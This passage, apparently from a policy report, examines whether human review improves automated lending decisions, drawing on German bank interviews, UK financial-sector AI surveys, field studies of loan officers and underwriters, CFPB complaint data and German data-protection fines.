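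The stakes were also low. A bad choice cost Green and Chen's participants a few cents, and the bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment earned an average of €4.40. None of them had to justify an €8,000 loss to a manager. Real reviewers are probably more reluctant to approve a doubtful loan, because their manager will notice a default more easily than a wrong refusal. Data on real loans can show how staff behave when the stakes are higher, especially where chance determines which cases a person reviews.

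A bank could run a better experiment by giving its own reviewers made-up challenges to credit refusals and randomly varying whether they see the score or the documents first. Some of the cases would contain a data error and the documents to prove it. With about 150 of these flawed cases in each group, the bank would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference if reviewers corrected 60 percent of the errors in one group and 75 percent in the other. It should also include challenges to correct refusals, because otherwise a reviewer who approved everyone would get a perfect result.

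## Interviews and surveys: who inside a lender can change a decision

Bank employees can depart from the software's advice only if their job allows it, whereas participants in the experiments always could. Interviews in Germany suggest that the employees customers usually meet have almost no power to change a clear refusal, while specialists they rarely meet have a lot.

### Who can do what in a German bank

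The German study of consumer lending by Züger and colleagues began with a roundtable of 13 experts from banks, credit bureaus, research and campaign groups. The researchers mapped the lending process from this discussion, then interviewed 19 experts to fill the gaps. Those from lenders worked in roles from management to auditing and IT, and the others included people from Schufa, the financial supervisor BaFin, consumer organisations and debt advice. The fieldwork ran from May to September 2024, according to *human in the loop*, the project page of HIIG, the research institute behind the study. It therefore predates the new right to a review by the lender.

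A longer German account of the same research, *Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), describes what each person can do when the bank's system shows a green, yellow or red light.

| Person | Influence on the decision | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Sets the rules behind the lights | Works through general rules |
| Front-desk employee | Helps with the form, comments on yellow cases, flags unusual red ones | Can't approve a red case |
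| Risk analyst | Approves or refuses yellow cases, even against the rating | Normally sees only yellow cases |
| Applicant | Can ask for another look at a red case | Has to know to ask |

Front-desk staff can look up the score and the data behind it, but the system doesn't show these automatically and staff rarely check. If Ms Brandt had applied at a branch, the employee who told her about the refusal might not have known that an old debt had caused it.

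In the study by Züger and colleagues, someone more senior re-examines a red case only if the front desk flags it as an exception or the customer expressly asks. A re-examination at the customer's request is the closest thing in the study to a human review after a refusal. The researchers don't report how often customers ask or how often their requests succeed.

Risk analysts have far more freedom. They see the rating and everything else the bank knows, and a credit risk expert said they sometimes approve applicants with poor ratings and refuse applicants with good ones. How they use this freedom may depend on their incentives, since a bonus for lending more encourages risk and personal blame for defaults discourages it. One interviewee thought supervisors increasingly preferred automated processes to human discretion.

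Analysts typically decide one or two cases a day, which is probably too slow for small loans. At 1.5 cases a day, an analyst decides about 330 a year. If the analyst costs the bank €90,000 a year, each case costs about €270, more than a fifth of the interest Ms Brandt would pay on €8,000 over four years at 7 percent. A bank is unlikely to spend that much on every challenge to a small-loan decision, so her reviewer will probably have much less time per case than these analysts.

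The lights also affect how much a later review can add. After a yellow light, an analyst has already considered the case, so the bank should give the review to someone else. After a red light, the reviewer may be the first person to consider the case.

### Cases that staff handled outside the system

An adviser to business customers at HypoVereinsbank, a large German bank, told the researchers about parents on parental leave who wanted a mortgage. The adviser had not expected the bank to be able to lend to them. A caseworker found their situation understandable and told the adviser to process the application manually, and the bank granted the loan.

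The same adviser described the man with the severance pay and said a person could overrule the system's refusal. Züger and colleagues don't report whether the man got the loan, so his case is good evidence that a person can recognise the problem, but not that the bank solved it.

The parents got their mortgage because someone recognised their situation before the bank made a final decision, so no decision was reversed. People who apply online may have no contact with an employee who could do the same, so a review after the refusal may be their first chance to explain unusual circumstances.

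According to the adviser, many online applications have no free text field, so customers can't enter facts that the bank didn't ask about. Rerunning the same application would only repeat the refusal, so the reviewer has to ask the applicant what is missing.

Interviewees said applicants' own mistakes on the forms were also an obstacle to getting a loan. Front-desk staff can catch such mistakes at a branch, but an online applicant who types €240 instead of €2,400 for his monthly income may never find out why the bank refused him. Showing applicants their data in the refusal letter would reveal these mistakes too.

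### When human judgement counts against the customer

The adviser also described the opposite case. A business customer looked like a good borrower, but a colleague in the credit department objected because another customer in the same industry had once defaulted. The adviser thought software would have looked only at the figures.

One default is weak evidence against an industry. If 3 percent of all borrowers default and the bank has lent to 30 firms in an industry, the chance of at least one default is about 60 percent (1 − 0.97³⁰), even if the industry is no riskier than average. A reviewer could discount the colleague's objection only if it had been recorded, because otherwise the file would contain good figures and a refusal with no explanation.

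A financial researcher gave the study a second example. A bank's representative had said at a conference that the bank refuses even consumer loans that look sound if the employee handling them has a bad gut feeling. Such a refusal may be harder to challenge than Ms Brandt's because there is no wrong entry to correct.

Debt advisers worried more about loans that banks approve too easily. One had seen application forms that made people's finances look better than they were. Borrowers who have just received a loan have little reason to challenge the decision, so a right to review does little about this kind of mistake.

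Züger and colleagues conclude that exceptions were important for ensuring equal treatment. But the parental leave case also suggests that exceptions can make treatment unequal, since another couple with the same finances might have met a less helpful caseworker. If a bank thinks such an exception is justified, it should write it into its rules so that the result doesn't depend on who handles the case.

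These examples are weaker evidence about small consumer loans than they first appear. One adviser supplied most of them, and they include a mortgage and a business loan. The financial researcher said that personal judgement matters more for mortgages than for consumer loans. The interviewees were also describing their own profession, mostly at banks in one country, and four of the 19 worked for HypoVereinsbank. Züger and colleagues acknowledge that practice elsewhere in the industry may differ. The study did not collect repayment data, which would be needed to tell whether staff judgement makes better loans.

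### What staff believe about the software

Managers told the researchers that their systems followed fixed rules, but some staff who used them every day called them AI. The HypoVereinsbank adviser was unsure but thought the bank's system was probably AI. Züger and colleagues found that even experts directly involved in lending sometimes greatly overestimated what the software could do.

A reviewer who believes that the software weighs a customer's whole situation may assume that it has already taken the severance pay into account. The interviews did not test whether such beliefs change decisions, but a bank could easily prevent the misunderstanding by giving reviewers a list of the facts the software uses.

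The label "rule-based" is also ambiguous. BaFin's *When an algorithm decides on the loan* (2023) reports that German lenders typically use established techniques such as logistic regression, which estimates the chance of default from past loans. BaFin counts this as machine learning, whereas Züger and colleagues were mainly ruling out neural networks. Both descriptions could fit the same bank if a statistical model calculates the risk and fixed rules turn the result into a green, yellow or red light.

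Züger and colleagues also found that no single person or institution understood the whole process, which makes errors from outside the bank harder to trace. A lawyer they interviewed said some firms that report data to Schufa had made systematic errors, and that people who asked to have these entries deleted almost always succeeded. The lawyer had never heard of Schufa using such complaints to identify unreliable firms. Schufa says it checks data with its customers and takes regular samples. A lawyer mostly sees people with serious disputes, so this account doesn't show how common the errors are.

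### How far lenders automate

The German interviewees insisted that people make the decisions. BaFin found that some banks fully automate instalment loans, usually with no employee involved. An employee does take part when the customer is new, but may only document the rating, confirm the terms and enter them in the contract. BaFin found no full automation in mortgage lending, where staff must check the data and the property's value.

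BaFin used its own data on smaller banks and information from banking associations, IT providers and credit agencies, so its findings depend less on how bank employees see their own role. However, it did not publish the share of banks that automate fully. Both accounts can be true, since banks and loan types differ.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey with the FCA, asked 118 firms about their use of AI. The firms reported that 55 percent of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making. Of those uses, 24 percent were semi-autonomous, meaning that the system could make a range of decisions alone but was designed to involve people in critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2 percent of all uses were fully autonomous.

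The 2 percent figure is a share of AI uses, so it doesn't show how many decisions software makes alone. Suppose a bank uses AI for 50 purposes, and one of these uses decides all of its 100,000 card applications a year without human involvement. Only 2 percent of the bank's AI uses are fully autonomous, but every card applicant gets an automated decision. The survey also covered much more than lending. Operations and IT accounted for about 22 percent of uses and retail banking for 11 percent.

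The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, cites 55 percent as the share of financial firms' AI applications that involve automated decision-making. That share includes systems that pass difficult cases to people, but the ICO defines automated decisions as having no meaningful human involvement. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many systems fall under the UK's rules on human review.

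The ICO cites a government survey in which 1 percent of UK businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10 percent of large ones, reported using automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" and infers that people remain involved. The label is poor evidence of that, because staff may accept every recommendation.

#### The 2026 survey

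The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) updates the survey. It found that 86 percent of the 196 firms used AI, up from 75 percent in 2024, but The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the respondents and the scope of the questions had changed. Most of the survey's detailed results come from 105 firms that completed it in full.

Much of the new interest is in AI agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks on their own. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 80 percent of respondents had deployed agents, mostly to recommend actions to people. Only 2 percent had given agents broad autonomy. That 2 percent is a share of firms, while the 2 percent in 2024 was a share of AI uses, so the matching figures don't mean that the level of automation has stayed the same.

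Fewer than 10 percent of firms expected agents to take decisions such as approving customer outcomes, even counting planned deployments. That is reassuring about agents, but we can infer little from it about automatic refusals, because a bank can refuse Ms Brandt with just a scorecard and a cut-off.

The wording of a survey can also change the results. In a survey by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, reported by CIO Dive, 62 percent of financial firms had deployed agents, and 93 percent of those firms gave the agents autonomy. That is about 58 percent of all the firms, compared with 2 percent in the British survey. The surveys covered different firms, but much of the gap probably comes from the difference between "autonomy" and "broad autonomy". A more useful figure for people who want a review would be the share of refused applicants whose case a person had considered before the refusal,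 which lenders could calculate from their own records.

#### Whether firms are ready to review decisions

In 2024, 46 percent of the firms surveyed by the Bank of England said they only partly understood the AI they used, and 34 percent said they understood it completely. The firms attributed the gaps in their understanding mainly to models from other companies. By 2026, outside suppliers provided 53 percent of the systems that firms rated as high-impact, according to Lewis Silkin. A reviewer with full authority to change a decision may therefore still need a supplier's help to find out what went wrong.

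When the FCA examined firms' use of AI in 2026, it found that some had introduced AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate problems or challenge decisions. The findings cover financial services generally, so they don't show how common this is among lenders.

### What consumers know

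The ICO cites a survey in which 91 percent of UK adults were concerned that computers would increasingly make important decisions about them without human involvement. This result doesn't show how many of them knew they had a right to a review or how to challenge a decision.

Only 40 percent of consumers recognise that they have no recourse if they act on financial advice from a general AI tool, according to an FCA figure reported in The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). The rest may expect a remedy that doesn't exist. A refused loan applicant can make the opposite mistake and accept as final a decision that the lender would have to review.

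A lender could survey 500 refused applicants a month after sending their letters to find out how many know that a person can review the decision. If only 150 know, the letters haven't informed most of the applicants, however often the lender reverses decisions. The lender should also ask whether they read the letter, because clearer wording won't help those who didn't.

Customers particularly need to know about their right to ask for a review at the German banks that Züger and colleagues describe. If front-desk staff see nothing unusual in a red case, the bank will look at it again only if the customer asks. These banks varied in how much they told refused customers, and some gave the main reasons only on request.

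## Loan data on human changes to machine decisions

People seem to improve a machine's lending decisions when they get information the machine didn't have, but often make them worse when they only judge the same data again. This is the most plausible reading of four large studies of real loans, which at first seem to disagree. None of the studies followed applicants whose refusal a lender later reversed, so they are only indirect evidence about what a review would do for Ms Brandt or the man with the severance pay.

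### Extra checks at LendingClub

LendingClub, a US online lender, let an algorithm set each borrower's interest rate and then verified some borrowers' details. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) uses the lender's records from 2007 to 2020 to compare verified and unverified borrowers with identical credit profiles. LendingClub picks some people for verification at random, so the study treats the human review that follows as random.

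Verified borrowers got significantly higher interest rates than otherwise identical borrowers. The increases also helped predict who would default, beyond what the algorithm's rate predicted.

A higher rate can cause a default by making the loan harder to repay. To test this, Woo and colleagues used a 2016 shock to LendingClub's funding, because such shocks can change interest rates for reasons unrelated to any one borrower. They concluded that the rate increases mainly reflected risk that the reviewers had noticed.

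Reviewers may also have raised rates out of caution, and the researchers' model allows for this. Suppose a reviewer thinks the right rate for someone is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 16 percent. If charging a point too little worries the reviewer twice as much as charging a point too much, the reviewer's best choice is 14 percent rather than the midpoint of 13, so the borrower pays an extra point even though the reviewer found nothing against them.

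The study's weak point is its assumption that LendingClub chose at random whom to verify. LendingClub's *When and Why We Verify Income and Income Source* lists four reasons for a check: random selection, something in the person's credit profile or application, conflicting details, and suspected fraud. Since 2008, the company has verified income or its source for 69.6 percent of issued loans. If it checks a man because his stated income looks too high for his job, and he later defaults, the warning sign was there before the review. Matching on credit profiles may not remove this problem.

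The researchers also argue that reviewers processed the same information differently from the algorithm. But verification often produces new information. *FedIncome* (2026) explains that "verified" in LendingClub's data means that documents such as payslips or tax returns support the stated income. A reviewer who has seen these documents has information the algorithm lacked. In one set of loans, LendingClub found that about 11 percent of borrowers had materially overstated their income, according to American Banker's *Biggest online lenders don't always check key borrower details*. LendingClub also verifies some incomes electronically, which may involve no human judgement.

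### Loan officers with the final say

The second study covers a small-business lender in China that let AI make loan decisions alone from 2021 to mid-2023 and then brought back loan officers. A new cap on interest rates had limited how much it could charge risky borrowers, and it wanted customers who were hard to assess from data alone.

The AI now analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The lender assigns each application to a loan officer at random. The officer talks online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who handled the application, and then makes the final decision.

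In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. They compared the profit on each loan with an estimate of what the lender would have earned by following the AI.

| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | CNY 126,947 | CNY 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
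| Profit | CNY 12,109 (estimated) | CNY 13,153 |

The officers' decisions earned about 9 percent more per loan than the AI's recommendations would have, mainly because the officers lent more. They earned about 8.1 yuan for every 100 yuan of approved credit, compared with an estimated 9.5 yuan under the AI's recommendations. The officers' changes reduced the profit on about 43 percent of the loans.

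The AI had recommended refusing 61 percent of the borrowers in the sample. The study could hardly have shown that these refusals were right, even though the figure looks like strong evidence that they were often wrong. Chen and colleagues assumed that the lender would have replaced each refused loan with one to someone else at the average interest rate, and that the new borrower would have repaid just as well as the one refused. The study therefore doesn't count any benefit from avoiding bad borrowers. This may have little effect on the profit figures, since the lender eventually recovered almost all the money it lent.

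The study gives better evidence on when officers help, because those results also held for loans with little risk of default. Officers had to write down their reasons, and when their notes explained a lawsuit or unusual cash flow, their profit relative to the AI's was about 0.44 yuan per 100 yuan lent higher than on other loans. The gain was similar when the notes described family support for the borrower. This is encouraging for the man with the severance pay, who also has an explanation for figures that look bad.

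Officers did worse by about 1 yuan per 100 lent when they came from the same hometown as the borrower. They did worse by about 1.5 yuan when the borrower also owed money to other lenders, where the AI's ability to process a lot of data should help most. Their contribution was slightly lower during the busiest hours of the day.

In July 2024 the lender began to base half of each officer's evaluation on the default rate of past loans. After this change, information about family support and business prospects added more value and hometown ties did less damage, but fatigue and distrust of the AI did more damage.

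The lender kept no information about refused applicants and told the researchers that privacy rules forbid it. The researchers therefore could not track what happened to these applicants, and the lender could not rerun the decision if someone later challenged a refusal.

### A car lender that assigned applications at random

The strongest of the four designs comes from a large US car lender that introduced automated underwriting (deciding whether and on what terms to lend) in 2013. The lender randomly assigned each application to the machine or a human underwriter. About 2 million applications from 4,000 car dealerships led to roughly 140,000 loans.

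*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports that the machine's loans were 10.2 percent more profitable than the human underwriters' loans and had a 6.8 percent lower default rate. In an earlier presentation, Jansen and colleagues gave the differences in percentage points. The human underwriters' loans returned a profit of 26.4 percent of the money invested, and the machine's returned 2.7 points more. The machine's default rate was 1.6 points lower, although it charged 0.44 points more interest.

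The underwriters' incentives explain part of the gap. Dealers choose among competing lenders, so an underwriter who offers a low rate is more likely to win the loan. Underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract, plus a quarterly payment that depended on how their loans performed, according to *Rise of the Machines*, Indarte's (2021) discussion of the study.

Human underwriters' behaviour near one of the lender's limits fits this explanation. To lend a risky borrower more than 125 percent of the car's value, an underwriter needed an exception and had to charge more. Underwriters approved a cluster of risky loans just below that limit. In that range, the machine's default rate within three years was 8 percentage points lower than theirs, and its profit advantage grew to about 28 percent.

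The machine also processed the data better. Jansen and colleagues explain in their online appendix that underwriters used guidelines to sort borrowers into risk tiers with set interest rates, while the machine put the same kinds of facts into an equation. The underwriters and the machine performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but the machine's advantage grew when default was harder to predict.

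Random assignment makes the study good evidence about the two processes as a whole. It is weaker evidence about individual decisions, because the data contain only loans that the lender approved and the dealer accepted. Indarte points out that data on rejected applicants would have been better. The underwriters also replaced the machine rather than reviewing its decisions, so the study shows what happens when a person decides without the machine's recommendation.

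### When the pandemic changed the conditions

Many lenders still employ underwriters, even though machines seem to do so well. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) suggests that this is because people adapt faster when conditions change suddenly. Ford Credit and Capital One approved almost all their car loans automatically between 2018 and 2022, while Nissan's finance company still had people decide more than half.

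Khoei looked for credit scores at which a lender's use of automation jumped. At Nissan, software became 16 percentage points more likely to make the decision once a borrower's score reached 720. Volkswagen's finance company had similar jumps at 660 and 700. Borrowers just above and just below these scores should be similar, so comparing them comes close to a randomized experiment.

Among 179,968 loans near these scores, automated and human decisions led to similar default rates before the pandemic. Afterwards, the default rate on automated loans rose relative to loans that people approved, by 3.6 percentage points within a year of the loan, 9.1 points within two years and 14.3 points within three. The gap narrowed over the following years, probably because lenders updated their models with newer data.

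Khoei thinks underwriters recognised that government support had inflated credit scores and that some industries were about to lay people off. Their loans were smaller relative to the value of the car, which fits this account. Lenders that combined people and software raised the share of loans sent to human review by only 2.6 percentage points, because they couldn't quickly hire and train more underwriters.

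The estimate of 14.3 points applies at most to the small group of loans whose treatment depended on which side of the cutoff they fell, and its margin of error is wide. It can't describe automated loans in general. Software had approved about a third of the loans near the cutoffs, and only 2.7 percent of the loans near the cutoffs defaulted within three years. Even if every default had been on an automated loan, only about 8 percent of automated loans would have defaulted.

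Khoei also compared whole lenders, using about 4.5 million loans. The share of loans that defaulted within a year rose by 1.2 percentage points at fully automated lenders relative to lenders that used both methods. But the averages in the paper imply that defaults fell overall, from about 1.9 percent of loans made before the pandemic to about 0.5 percent of later ones. This overall fall could account for much of the relative rise even if the models did not fail.

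Before the pandemic, 2.5 percent of borrowers at the mixed lenders defaulted within a year, compared with 0.4 percent at the automated ones. If government support had halved both rates, the mixed lenders' rate would have fallen by 1.25 points and the automated lenders' by 0.2 points. The automated lenders would appear to have done about 1 point worse, even though defaults had halved at both.

Khoei adjusts for credit score and income in each period, which should remove some of this effect in the comparison of lenders. The comparison near the cutoffs is more exposed to the effect, because it assumes that a given difference in credit scores mattered as much after the pandemic began as before. Before the pandemic, the three-year default rate was 4.8 percent below the cutoffs and 3.5 percent above them. If defaults fell by 60 percent on both sides, this gap would shrink by about 0.8 percentage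 points. Khoei's method divides the change in the gap by the extra share of automated loans above the cutoffs, about 5.6 percent, so a change of 0.8 points would produce an estimate of roughly 14 points.

It is still reasonable to expect people to notice a new kind of crisis before a model trained on old data detects it. Khoei's results fit that expectation but don't establish it.

### Why the results differ

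The Chinese loan officers probably did better than the car underwriters mainly because they could question the applicant, while the underwriters mostly had the same kinds of facts as the machine. Liu studied more than 30,000 loans from another Chinese small-business lender and found that a machine-learning rule outperformed loan officers. Chen and colleagues attribute that result to the officers' limited ability to process hard data.

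An experiment on trade credit, which suppliers give to business customers, had a similar result. Costello, Down and Mehta gave half of the lenders more freedom to depart from a machine's recommendation. According to Chen and colleagues, this reduced credit risk on average, especially for private companies without social media accounts, about which a machine is likely to have little data.

Knowing why the machine reached its recommendation also helps. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) describes a field experiment that varied whether loan evaluators could see the algorithm's main reasons. In an interview for Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explains that evaluators who saw the reasons did not disagree much more often, but chose better cases to disagree on. They rejected fewer qualified borrowers without approving many more risky ones,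 though too much disagreement made decisions worse.

The loan data only partly support the common view that software should handle ordinary cases and humans unusual ones. They support it for cases like that of the man with the severance pay, where the available data leave out a fact that a reviewer can learn from the applicant. But human underwriters did especially badly on the loans that Jansen and colleagues call complex, whose outcomes are hard to predict from the available data, for instance because the borrower has a low credit score and a lot of debt.

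Some human judgement may also be predictable enough to automate. *Managers versus Machines* (2022), a study of bank managers who revised scorecard ratings for business loans, found that an algorithm could predict their final ratings with more than 95 percent accuracy. This may partly be because the managers left many ratings almost unchanged.

The car underwriters also avoided the anchoring seen in the laboratory experiments because, unlike someone reviewing a refusal, they never saw the machine's answer.

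### What is good for the lender may be bad for the borrower

All four studies measure decisions mainly by profit or default, which are the lender's measures of success. Borrowers also care about whether they get the loan, what it costs and what happens if they have trouble repaying it.

| Study | What the lender got from human decisions | What borrowers got |
|---|---|---|
| Woo and colleagues | Better prediction of default | Higher interest rates |
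| Chen and colleagues | More profit per loan on average | Larger, cheaper and longer loans |
| Jansen and colleagues | Less profit and more defaults than with the machine | Lower interest rates |
| Khoei | Fewer defaults than on automated loans after the pandemic began | Smaller loans and lower interest rates |

LendingClub's reviewers may have judged risk correctly and still left borrowers worse off. Raising the rate on a four-year €8,000 loan from 7 to 9 percent adds about €360 in interest. An applicant who asks for a review after a refusal might accept the higher rate, but one already approved at 7 percent would be better off without a review.

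The car lender's machine created a similar conflict. An extra 0.44 percentage points on a five-year, $15,000 loan at about 19 percent costs the borrower around $217. Borrowers the machine approved defaulted less often, which is good for them too, but the machine may have chosen different people than the underwriter would have. Someone both would have approved may simply have paid more.

More lending isn't always good for borrowers either. The Chinese lender pursued late payers so persistently that it rarely lost its money. If calls and visits failed, it could contact a borrower's relatives, acquaintances or business partners to put social pressure on them. An officer who overrides a refusal can therefore make a profitable loan that seriously harms the borrower but still counts as a success in the study.

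Average results can also hide who benefits. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), citing earlier research, reports that most lender overrides are either no better than random or favour already advantaged groups. The hometown ties in the Chinese data show one way this can happen, since borrowers with a personal connection may get better terms while the lender earns less and other applicants gain nothing.

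A few researchers have studied whether customers benefit from human changes to machine decisions. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment at a large European savings bank, found that giving a human banker the final say over AI-generated investment advice did not make the advice worse. This finding may not apply to loans, because a lender and borrower have opposite interests when they set an interest rate, while an investment adviser and customer both want good advice.

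### How to test reversals of refusals

The four loan datasets cover human decisions made before or at the time of lending. They record repayment only when the lender made a loan, so they can't show how refused applicants would have repaid. People who challenge a refusal may also differ from other applicants, perhaps because they have better evidence or need the money more urgently.

A lender could assign challenges to reviewers at random, which would let it study reversals without denying anyone a human review. Some reviewers will be stricter than others, so chance will partly decide who gets a loan. Where the data were false, as in Ms Brandt's case, the lender should first correct them and rerun the decision, so that the result doesn't depend on the reviewer. Random assignment is for cases that need judgement, such as the one involving severance pay.

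Suppose strict and lenient reviewers each handle 1,000 such challenges:

| | Strict reviewers | Lenient reviewers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals reversed and loans made | 100 | 300 | 200 |
| Defaults within two years | 5 | 29 | 24 |

The lenient reviewers' loans have an average default rate of 9.7 percent, but the 200 extra loans they approved produced 24 extra defaults, a rate of 12 percent. If the bank accepts a default risk of at most 10 percent, those extra loans were too risky on average, even though the lenient reviewers' overall rate is within the limit. This calculation assumes that the lenient reviewers would also have approved everyone the strict ones approved. Having two reviewers assess some of the same files would help to check that.

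To measure the effect on applicants, the researchers should compare everyone in the two groups, including those who still didn't get a loan. With the applicants' consent, they could use credit bureau data and surveys to find out who borrowed elsewhere, what those loans cost and who fell behind on bills. If 8 percent of one group and 6 percent of the other fell behind, the study would need about 2,550 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A bank with 2,000 suitable challenges a year would need more than two and a half years to collect enough cases, so it would make sense for several banks to take part.

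The researchers should also count offers that applicants turn down. If reviewers reverse 400 refusals but 100 of the applicants have already borrowed elsewhere and decline the loan, the repayment data will cover only 300 loans. The other 100 reversals may have been correct but came too late.

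## Disputes, complaints and enforcement cases

Public records cover many cases in which people challenged a company after it had acted, but rarely show whether the challenge changed a credit decision. American regulators mostly count corrected credit files, and the British ombudsman counts complaints it upheld. No authority appears to publish how many people ask for a human review of an automated credit decision, or how many succeed.

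### What the American figures count

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau received about 6.6 million complaints in 2025, almost 19 times as many as in 2019. Credit reporting accounted for 88 percent of them, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). Fewer than 6.6 million people complained, because one person can complain about several companies at once and each complaint counts separately. The total excludes disputes sent only to a credit bureau.

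The table shows how companies closed the complaints that the CFPB sent them. The remaining cases were mostly administrative replies and late or missing answers.

| Product | Money | Other relief | Explanation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit reporting | under 1% | 40% | 51% |
| Credit card | 12% | 19% | 63% |
| Checking or savings account | 10% | 5% | 83% |
| Personal loan | 3% | 4% | 86% |
| Vehicle loan or lease | 2% | 6% | 88% |
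| Mortgage | 2% | 3% | 91% |

"Other relief" includes correcting a credit report, restoring access to an account and stopping unwanted calls from debt collectors. It presumably also includes approving a loan the bank had previously refused, since there is no separate category for changed decisions. The 4 percent for personal loans combines these different kinds of relief and covers every kind of complaint about the loans, so it is not a reversal rate. People who complain about a refusal may get relief more or less often than the average. Similarly, the 5 percent for checking and savings accounts does not measure how often banks reopen closed accounts.

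Companies choose the category themselves. The CFPB found that their choices generally matched their written replies. Where it found a mismatch, the company had most often chosen "explanation" even though the customer had received some relief, so the true relief rates may be slightly higher than reported.

If Ms Brandt complained to the CFPB and her credit bureau marked the old debt as repaid, her case would count as relief whether or not her bank then lent her the money.

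### Why the success rate keeps changing

The three big US credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, reported relief in 25 percent of complaints in 2019 and in less than 2 percent in 2021 (ABA Banking Journal, 2022). By 2025 the rate was 40 percent for all credit reporting complaints, including those about other companies. The accuracy of credit files can't have changed that much in six years. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) points to a change in how the bureaus responded. In 2021 they began to answer most complaints with administrative replies, which don't deal with the substance, and in 2022 they largely stopped doing so.

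The rate has since fallen again at two of them. ProPublica found that TransUnion's relief rate began to drop sharply in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October, and that Experian's also fell sharply. It links the decline to the weakening of the CFPB. SAN's *Gutted Consumer Financial Protection Bureau leaves some without credit help* reports that Equifax's rate did not fall in the same way, and that Equifax had agreed with the CFPB to make reforms and accept continued oversight. Three companies are too few to prove that supervision made the difference, but the comparison suggests that a person's chance of a correction depends partly on how closely regulators oversee the bureau.

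The bureaus could reply that they now receive many more worthless complaints. Credit repair firms file complaints for their clients, and people on social media teach others how to file them. In 2025 companies returned about 469,800 complaints on suspicion of fraud, and one bureau returned more than 90 percent of these. The CFPB agrees that people misuse the system, but it doesn't report how many of these suspicions were correct.

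Filters against mass complaints can also stop honest ones. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) describes bureau software that rejects batches of complaints that share phrases and sentences, which is a problem for people who use ChatGPT to write theirs. If Ms Brandt asked a chatbot for help, her letter might be rejected for resembling thousands of others, even though her bank statement was genuine.

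About half of the complaints that the CFPB sent to the three credit bureaus between January 2024 and June 2025 concerned errors or poor investigations and came from people who said they had already tried to fix the problem with the bureau. Around 90 percent of complainants reported an earlier dispute, but Equifax confirmed one in only about 37 percent of cases and TransUnion in about 30 percent, while Experian's figure matched or exceeded the complainants'. Nobody can calculate how often first disputes succeed if complainants and bureaus disagree about whether those disputes took place.

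A second attempt is also slow. In the most recent months, all three bureaus took more than 50 days on average to answer complaints. With the 30 days a bureau generally has for the original dispute, Ms Brandt's bank would wait about 80 days to see a corrected file. She might not learn much from the answer, either, since the CFPB found replies that a bureau had used more than 1,000 times in nearly identical form. A standard reply can be correct, but it won't explain why a particular bank statement wasn't convincing.

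The CFPB has decided to stop publishing the text people write in their complaints, according to American Banker's *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*. This will make it harder for outsiders to study refusals in this data, because those texts were the best way to identify people who had complained about a refusal.

### The British ombudsman and the missing count

The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service decides disputes between customers and financial firms, and its decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it. It received just over 300,000 complaints in the year to March 2025 and upheld roughly a third of those it resolved.

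The ombudsman upholds a complaint when it finds that the firm treated the customer unfairly. The remedy may be compensation, a corrected credit file or an instruction to reconsider the matter. Many complaints about credit come from borrowers who say that the lender should have refused them, which is the opposite of Ms Brandt's complaint. When they win, these borrowers typically get back interest and charges. Someone whose bank closed an account with too little notice may win compensation without having the account reopened.

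In May 2026, a parliamentary group asked the German government how many credit bureau entries were wrong or unlawful. The government replied that it had no findings and referred the group to the data protection authorities of the German states, according to the Bundesregierung's *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (2026). Without that number, it is hard to estimate how many refusals would deserve a review.

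Regulators could close the gap with little extra work by asking each lender to report its yearly numbers of automated refusals, requests for review, changed decisions, and loans that customers took up after a change. Lenders need most of these numbers to monitor their own systems anyway.

### Two fines for missing explanations

A Berlin bank's software rejected a credit card application from a customer with a good credit history and a high income, and the bank would not explain why when the customer asked. The Berlin data protection commissioner fined the bank €300,000 (BlnBDI, *Computer sagt Nein*, 2023). This was more than half of the €549,410 in fines that the authority imposed on private organisations that year (BlnBDI, 2024).

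Enforcement Tracker's *Deutsche Kreditbank* names the bank and lists the articles it breached. The bank violated the right to contest an automated decision, among others, because its silence made it hard for the customer to appeal. IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making* quotes Commissioner Meike Kamp as saying that those affected "must be able to understand the automated decision".

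Two years later, Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 in a similar case, according to HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025). The company's software had refused credit cards to several customers despite their good creditworthiness, and the company did not adequately answer their requests for reasons. The company accepted the fine, which would have been higher if it had not cooperated and made considerable efforts to improve how it handles such requests.

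Neither fine shows that the refusals themselves were wrong. A bank may refuse someone with a good credit record under another rule, for example because the person already has several cards. The customers asked for the reasons partly to find out whether something like this had happened.

There is also no public sign that any of these customers got a new decision. The Hamburg announcement describes a better process for handling requests but mentions no reopened applications. The company may have reconsidered some applications privately, but a fine doesn't require it to. The money goes to the state, and customers who want compensation have to claim it separately.

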